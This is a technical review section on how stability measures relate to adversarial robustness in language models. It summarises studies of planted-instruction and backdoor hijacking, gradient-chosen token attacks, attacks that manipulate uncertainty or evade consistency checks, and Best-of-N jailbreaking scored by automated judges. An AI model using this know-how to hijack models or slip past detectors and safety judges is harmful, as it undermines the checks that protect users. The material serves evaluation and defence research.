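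### Prompts meant to mislead

*Trait and Consistency Evaluation* (Brom, Di Oliveira and Weigang, 2026) presents data that only weakly support its claim that small models under adversarial prompting can gain accuracy while losing stability, which it calls the adversarial compensation effect. If the claim were right, accuracy under attack could be misleading, since it would rise as the model became less stable.

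Five models answered 45 questions from each of three multiple-choice sets, in three prompt styles, with five runs each at temperature 1. The plain prompt asked for an answer and a brief explanation. The second asked for step-by-step reasoning. The adversarial prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, but warned that the model's reasoning might be flawed and the question might be misleading. It also added an option E for "none of these". This prompt was a fixed template, so it is a mild attack at most. The scores are weighted F1, which resembles accuracy, with standard errors between 0.01 and 0.02.

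| | Plain | Step by step | Adversarial | Instability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.09 |

Only GPT-4o mini clearly gained over the plain prompt. The adversarial prompt also asks for step-by-step reasoning, so the second column is a fairer comparison, and there the gain is 0.03, which could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 nano, the other model that the researchers describe as compact and fragile, got worse. Option E may explain some of the losses, because the correct answer was always one of the original four, so choosing E was always marked wrong.

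The five models scored one another's explanations for depth of reasoning and originality. The instability index combines those scores, their variances and the F1 score to measure how much a model's profile changes between the three prompt styles. It doesn't measure agreement between labels. Grok 3 mini was the least stable model by this index and also the most accurate. Brom and colleagues claim that GPT-4.1 nano's originality became erratic under the adversarial prompt, but the table they cite compares correct answers with incorrect ones, not one prompt with another.

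Three people also scored 135 of the explanations. Their scores had almost no correlation with the model judges' scores (−0.02 for depth and −0.01 for originality), although depth scores were moderately consistent within each panel. Brom and colleagues therefore advise against substituting the judges' scores for human ones. With five answers to every question under every prompt, they could have roughly estimated item entropy and directly tested whether the adversarial prompt made the answers less repeatable.

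*CodeCrash* (2025) measured repeatability under misleading input, but only as a check on its method. It gave 17 models short programs, with and without misleading text such as a comment containing a false hint, and asked for a program's output or input. Each model answered each question three times. In 231,726 of 241,944 cases (95.8%), the three answers were all right or all wrong.

That percentage combines clean and misleading versions, so it can't show whether the misleading text made answers less repeatable. However, there were only 10,218 mixed cases in total, and about 206,600 cases involved altered programs. Even if every mixed case came from an altered program, at least 95% of the altered cases were consistently right or consistently wrong, so the errors the misleading text caused were mostly repeatable. As with SimpleQA, three different wrong answers count as agreement, so the answers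 may have varied more than these figures show.

### Whether stability rises with accuracy

When GSM8K questions are reworded, the mismatch rate falls almost steadily as model accuracy rises, from 17.7% for Qwen 3 0.6B (62.7% accuracy) to 2.7% for GPT-4.1-mini (94.9% accuracy). These results seem to support the expectation that models become more stable as they get better at a task, so that instability needs no separate fix once a benchmark is nearly solved.

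Much of that fall is arithmetic. With only "right" and "wrong" as labels, two nearly perfect sets of answers can't differ very often. If a model is right on a share a of the original questions and its majority label is right on a share a′, two unrelated sets of labels would differ on

a(1 − a′) + (1 − a)a′

of the questions. That is 47.4% for Qwen 3 0.6B and 10.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Comparing the actual mismatch rates with these gives a chance-corrected agreement of 0.63 for the weaker model and 0.76 for the stronger. The same calculation gives 0.58 to 0.63 for the five models below 90% accuracy and 0.66 to 0.76 for the eight above it. So the better models really were more stable on this test, but by much less than the raw rates suggest.

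Among models of similar accuracy, the relationship largely disappears. GPT-5.5 had less than half the instability of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on MMLU-Pro while scoring slightly lower. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 was by far the most accurate of the 13 models, at 38.3%, but its mismatch rate of 13.9% was twice that of GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 15.7%. The smaller model was wrong on about 80% of the questions under both wordings, so fewer of its answers could change between right and wrong.

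Reasoning before answering often improves both. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step on MMLU-Pro, its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.2%, its instability under meaningless text fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and its worst-tail loss fell from 19.7 to 6.4. With reasoning switched on, Qwen 3 8B went from 47.4% to 72.9% on TruthfulQA, and its mismatch rate fell from 15.7% to 8.0%. But on SimpleQA, where reasoning can't supply a missing fact, its mismatch rate rose from 16.3% to 20.2%. Qwen 3 0.6B's rose from 9.1% to 28.4%, largely because it stopped declining most of the questions. (These comparisons are rough, since the researchers dropped answers on which their judges disagreed, and they dropped more of them when reasoning was on.)

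Training can also raise accuracy and instability together. Zhang and colleagues compared open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, on the older MMLU test:

| | Accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, before | 58.5% | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B, after | 78.5% | 8.4 | 40.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, before | 72.5% | 3.7 | 13.7 |
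| Qwen 3.5 9B, after | 73.8% | 6.3 | 21.3 |

These figures are based on the probability a model gave to the correct option, not on repeated runs. Post-training may make those probabilities more extreme, so that the same flip from one option to another would count as a larger change, which could account for part of the rise. In intermediate versions of another model, Olmo 3 7B, instability also grew as accuracy improved during the first stage of training. It then rose sharply and partly settled in the next stage.

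These results conflict less than they appear to. The GSM8K comparison covers models of very different ability on a nearly solved test, while the training comparison follows individual models on a test they still often fail. A model that answers almost every question correctly has little room for instability, but it may be quite unstable on harder questions.

A model with a perfect score can still be slightly unstable. With reasoning on, Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 3 32B answered every original MATH-500 question correctly (137 and 141 questions, after exclusions), but averaged 97.2% and 97.1% on the reworded versions. Both models had an entropy of 0.01, so entropy was no more useful than accuracy for distinguishing them.

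## Where stability and robustness come apart

A robust model has to be stable. If a model labels an attacked review "positive" in seven runs and "negative" in three, at least three of the ten labels are wrong, so the model isn't robust on that review. High entropy under attack is therefore enough to reject a claim of robustness, provided the review still has one correct label. A model with low entropy may still not be robust, because it may be repeating a wrong label or may fail under a different attack.

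### Errors that repeat

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene statistics and asked them to select genes by stated rules. The reference answers came from a standard statistical program. Each model answered each prompt ten times. Riasat compared gene lists with the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no genes in common.

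| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between runs, 20 borderline genes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Match with the reference, same task | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Match with the reference, strict threshold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Match with the reference, relaxed threshold | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Match between two wordings of a prompt | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

On the borderline task, all three models repeated themselves perfectly, but only Gemini was right. For two lists of 20 genes, an index of 0.14 means five genes in common. Gemini's answers to two wordings of another prompt shared only about three genes out of 20, although its answers to each wording were stable. (One wording stressed statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, so some change was reasonable.)

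Claude's zeros should be read with caution because an empty list also scores zero. Claude may have failed to read the table, since on a further prompt it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in it. The study used only one dataset, so it can't rank the models, but it does show that perfect agreement across runs is compatible with any level of correctness.

Agreement can also stay the same while accuracy falls. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage, and ran each version five times at temperature zero. The passages were fixed in advance, so this wasn't strictly an attack. With them, 37 of the 38 models became less accurate. Consistency here is 1 − a/5, where a is the number of times the answer changed over the five runs.

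| | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 55.2% | 0.860 |
| With the irrelevant passage | 43.6% | 0.867 |
| Original problem, explanation requested | 62.2% | 0.878 |
| With the irrelevant passage, explanation requested | 49.1% | 0.869 |

An evaluator who looked only at consistency would conclude that the passage had no effect. The averages hide a small difference between models, since the passage lowered consistency by 1.5 points in the 17 models that reason by default and raised it by about 1.7 points in the five with no reasoning mode. Akimitsu concludes that models without reasoning settle on one wrong answer while reasoning models waver. That may be right, but 1.7 points amounts to one fewer change of answer in about every twelve sets of five runs.

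Other studies have counted repeated errors directly. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under all five prompt styles on 77 of 200 medical questions. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested vision-language models on following paths in images and reporting a sequence of eight colours. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, which is far too often to be chance given how many sequences are possible.

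Entropy can't detect such errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took models' wrong answers to trivia and science questions and sampled 15 more answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then measured how often semantic entropy, the entropy of the answers' meanings, was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate was 82% to 92% for errors that varied between samples, but 36% to 54% for self-consistent errors.

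The second result was almost inevitable, because a self-consistent error has zero entropy by definition and no correct answer can have less. Among nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied across runs, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Entropy therefore misses a greater share of the larger models' errors.

### Instability as a warning of error

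Instability still predicts error in many settings. In the experiment by Arana and colleagues, the majority answer was wrong far more often when the five runs disagreed. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same association, with exceptions, in models that refine a whole answer in steps instead of writing it from left to right. The odds of a correct answer were 39% higher for each 0.1 rise in a measure of how strongly the runs concentrated on one answer. But 78 questions, or 13.4% of all the errors, had a stable wrong answer, and on 77 of them all 20 runs agreed.

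Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, looked for instability within a single answer instead of across runs. At each token t, they computed

I_t = JSD(p_t, p_{t−1}) + H(p_t),

where p_t is the set of probabilities for the next token and H is its entropy. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how far the probabilities have moved since the previous token. The instability of an answer is its largest I_t.

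For six small models, a wrong answer to a GSM8K arithmetic problem had higher instability than a right one 64% to 71% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the range was 57% to 68%. The signal is modest but consistent. Instability sometimes accompanies a successful correction, so its timing may also matter. In 100 answers from one model, accuracy was 46% when instability peaked in the first quarter of the answer and 14% when it peaked in the second half, though only 14 answers peaked that late.

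The relationship reversed on ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning. Llama 3.2 1B answered only eight of 300 questions (2.7%) correctly, and a wrong answer had higher instability than a right one just 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to most of the errors being stable. But guessing among ReClor's four options would score 25%, so the scoring method, which checked the first line of a short answer, probably rejected many answers because of their form. The eight it accepted may have been unusual in other ways. When an attack leaves a model with only a handful of correct answers, any link between stability and correctness is similarly fragile.

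*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested models that carry out a task through a series of actions. It counted a model as consistent on a task if its runs followed at most two different sequences. Consistent cases were more often right overall, but on the hardest tasks 52 of 61 were wrong, and for three of the four models they did worse than inconsistent cases. A high error rate was expected on these tasks because the study defined them as those the models usually failed. It is more surprising that consistent cases did worse than inconsistent ones, but this result is based on few cases.

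Comparing models by their consistency can also mislead. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something, such as an example of a concept, and then judge whether their own output met the request. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark accuracy. The study covered only ten models and measured a different kind of consistency from agreement between runs. The clinical test also consists of errors that language models had already made, so it may penalise models similar to those that made them.

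A second model can catch some stable errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues used this difference to improve an error detector trained on a model's internal activity. On a dataset it hadn't trained on, the detector ranked self-consistent errors above right answers 69% to 79% of the time. Adding the activity of a second model that read the same answer raised this to between 79% and 88%. For an attack study with known correct labels, reporting accuracy next to every stability figure is a simpler remedy.

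### Random changes and chosen changes

In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) showed how much random testing can overstate robustness. They used the gradient to search for a small change that would make an image classifier mislabel each test image. On the images where this worked, they tried 2,000 random changes, each up to five or ten times as large as the successful attack.

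| Image set | Numbers per image | Fooled by a chosen change | Of these, fooled by a random change up to 5 times as large | Up to 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2,700 | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3,072 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 classifier | 150,528 | 94.2% | not tested | 2.5% |
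| ImageNet, VGG19 classifier | 150,528 | 97.1% | not tested | 1.4% |

Geometry explains much of the gap. An image of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and the classifier divides that space into regions, each with a label. Suppose the nearest boundary is flat and lies a distance ε from the image. An attacker who knows the direction to the boundary can cross it with a change just longer than ε. A random change of length r is mostly parallel to the boundary and typically moves the image only about r/√n towards it.

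For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55, so a random change five times as long as the shortest attack covers only about 9% of the distance to a flat boundary. Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of crossing a flat boundary at random shrinks exponentially as n grows. With changes ten times as large, a flat boundary would produce almost no failures on CIFAR-10, but 41% of the vulnerable images failed. Either the boundaries curve or the attacks often missed the shortest route.

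They also show that the gap between random and chosen changes disappears when inputs lie very close to a boundary, because random changes cross it easily. Random testing is therefore least informative about the inputs on which the classifier looks most stable.

Chosen changes also do more damage than random ones in text, although this geometry doesn't transfer directly because a word swap isn't a small movement in a continuous space. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compared HotFlip, an attack that uses the gradient to choose replacement tokens, with random replacements at the same positions. In all six language models, with either 5% or 30% of the tokens replaced, HotFlip changed the output more and made the text harder for the model to predict. The experiment didn't measure labels, but the earlier BERT experiment did, and its attacks nearly always found a damaging version of a film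 review, which random swaps seldom did.

Finding a rare failure takes many paraphrases, just as it takes many repeated runs. If one paraphrase in a thousand fools the model, testing four at random would reveal the weakness 0.4% of the time, and testing about 3,000 would reveal it 95% of the time. Four paraphrases may still be a reasonable test of how the model handles ordinary rewording, since users don't search for the worst version.

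An attacker can do much better than average with a simple search. *Antares-Smaug* planted sentences and other text designed to steer Laya, an open model that assigns a probability to each of several named options. The table gives the success rate when the attacker tries several strings on each item and keeps the best one, counting only items that the model got right without an attack.

| Strings tried per item | 1 | 5 | 10 | 34 |
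|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 40% | 76% | 84% | 94% |
| Fine-tuned on similar tasks | 23% | 54% | 65% | 87% |
| Also trained on other attacks | 5% | 15% | 26% | 58% |

After training on other attacks, the average string rarely worked, but 58% of items were still vulnerable to at least one of the 34 strings. If every string had an independent 5% chance of working on every item, about 83% of items would have been vulnerable to at least one. The lower actual figure means that some items resisted many strings while others were vulnerable to several. Reporting success for several numbers of attempts, as the study does, is much more informative than reporting an average over strings.

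A model that withstands one type of change may not withstand another. *Antares-Smaug* cites *DecisionRobust* (2026), which found that models resistant to ordinary perturbations weren't necessarily resistant to planted instructions. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) proves an upper bound on a decision's vulnerability based on how reliably it survives small changes. The proof covers localised attacks, which stay close to the original input; for other attacks, Maloyan relies on a model fitted to experimental data. A stability score can therefore support a claim about attacks only if it covers the changes the attacker can make.

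### Entropy can rise or fall under attack

An attack can raise or lower entropy, even on a single review with two possible labels. Both can happen when the model labels the clean review correctly in every run and the attacker makes progressively stronger changes.

| Runs with the correct label | 100% | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item entropy in bits | 0 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0 |

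As the attack gets stronger, entropy rises until the model is equally likely to give either label, then falls as the model gives the wrong label more often. Low entropy may mean that the attack did nothing or that it succeeded completely. Entropy can also fall from the start if the model was undecided about the clean review and a planted command makes it favor one label.

Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DualSentinel*, found that token entropy was very low when an attack forced a model to write a particular text, through either a planted instruction or a backdoor (a hidden response trained into the model). In normal writing, next-token entropy was fairly high and varied a lot. While the model wrote the attacker's text, entropy mostly stayed below 0.01, which requires the top token to have a probability of about 99.9%. The researchers call this an "entropy lull" and attribute it to the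 attack fixing what comes next, which leaves the model no real choice.

A classifier that answers with one obvious word can have entropy as low as a hijacked model's. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless answers may be highly certain, so they add a second check. When entropy is low enough to suggest an attack, they put an instruction for a different task before the input and run the model again. On a normal input, the model switches to the new task, but a hijacked model tends to keep producing the attacker's text with low entropy. They report detecting nearly 100% of attacks with almost no false alarms.

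*Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) presents SENTRY, a broader approach that computes a weighted token entropy over the first ten tokens of a response and compares it with a threshold. The scores clearly separated benign, malicious and adversarial prompts on several families of models. DualSentinel checks for a sustained stretch of low entropy anywhere in the output, so the two methods could easily give different results for the same attack. A finding about token entropy also doesn't necessarily apply to the entropy of labels across runs.

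*Antares-Smaug* compared six warning signals that don't need correct labels. Three measured the model's confidence: the top probability, the margin between the top two options, and the entropy of the option probabilities. The other three measured how the answer changed when the researchers reversed the options, deleted option names from the text, or removed one sentence. The table shows how often four of the signals ranked a successfully attacked item above the same item without the attack, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers had held these attacks back while designing their defences.

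| Warning signal | Planted sentences and decoy options | Unicode tricks and irrelevant padding |
|---|---|---|
| Low top probability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Different answer with options reversed | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Shift after deleting option names | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Largest shift after removing one sentence | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The best signal for planted sentences was slightly worse than chance for the other kind of attack, and according to the study, no single signal covers both. Reversing the options comes closest, and of the six signals it is also the most similar to a test of perturbation stability. But with a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, it caught only about half of the successful attacks on new data and flagged 18% of the clean items.

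Confidence fell much more reliably under the character-level attacks than under planted sentences. The model often gave hijacked answers a very high probability. For one group of planted commands, the median top probability of the 894 hijacked answers was 0.97. An answer with that top probability has an entropy of at most about 0.3 bits, even with 12 options. Kalita and Singh's image classifiers tended to make more confident predictions on attacked images than on clean ones. Laya and the image classifiers give their probabilities in a single pass, so these results may not hold for a language model that writes its answer.

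An attacker may also target the stability measure. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, showed that an attacker can manipulate a language model's uncertainty without changing its top answer. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that attacks can badly distort the confidence that models express in words. Kalita and Singh's consistency check failed against an attack designed to evade it. An evaluator who uses a stability check to detect attacks should therefore test it against an attacker who knows how it works.

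### When automated judges agree

Some outputs have no label that a parser can extract. Evaluators often use other language models, sometimes several at once, to judge whether a response to a harmful request is itself harmful. Agreement between the judges then replaces agreement between runs.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with human labels on responses from four open models under five methods of attack, including asking directly. It defines agreement on a response as one minus the entropy of the verdicts in bits. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a 3–1 split 0.19 and a 2–2 split 0. For several types of harmful request, the average score was close to 1 even though the judges consistently contradicted the human labels.

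The judges' accuracy was often close to 50% on a balanced sample of 2,746 responses. People had labelled 6,642 responses, all of which another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, and considered 5,205 of them harmless. The judges may do better on unselected responses, because this selection left out most clear refusals, which are probably easier to judge. But evaluators count flagged responses as successful attacks, so errors on them inflate the success rate.

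Adding more judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. In the study, three of the judges were each right on 51% to 59% of responses overall, but on 17% to 30% of the responses that all the other judges got wrong. A majority vote would usually get those responses wrong too.

Attacks that make many attempts also collect more false alarms from the judges. Best-of-N repeatedly alters the spelling of a request at random and keeps the response a judge rates most likely to be harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack before the researchers corrected for false alarms, and the lowest afterward. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. An evaluator should also have people label a sample from every combination of model and attack, because the judges' accuracy varied with both. Agreement between judges still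 helps find ambiguous responses that people should read.

### Which claims the measures support

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same label in every clean run | The model usually repeats this label under these settings | Whether the label is right or would survive a change to the text |
| The same label for several random paraphrases | Ordinary rewording of this kind seldom changes the label | Whether a chosen rewording would |
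| Low item entropy under attack | The model repeats its labels on the attacked texts | Whether the attack failed or succeeded completely |
| Higher item entropy under attack than on clean text | The labels have become less repeatable | Whether accuracy fell, and whether the altered text is ambiguous |
| A flip rate close to its noise floor | This attack rarely changes the model's usual label | Whether the original labels were right, and what a stronger attack would do |
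| The correct label in every run under the strongest attack tried | The search found no failure within its budget | Whether another search would |
| Agreement between several judges | The judges reach similar verdicts | Whether people would agree with them |

Only a proof that covers every allowed change can establish adversarial robustness in the strict sense. Even without correct labels, the average share of the most common label sets an upper limit on accuracy, but this limit can be far above the actual accuracy. In the shared film review example, the limit under attack is 94%, while the actual accuracy is 72%.
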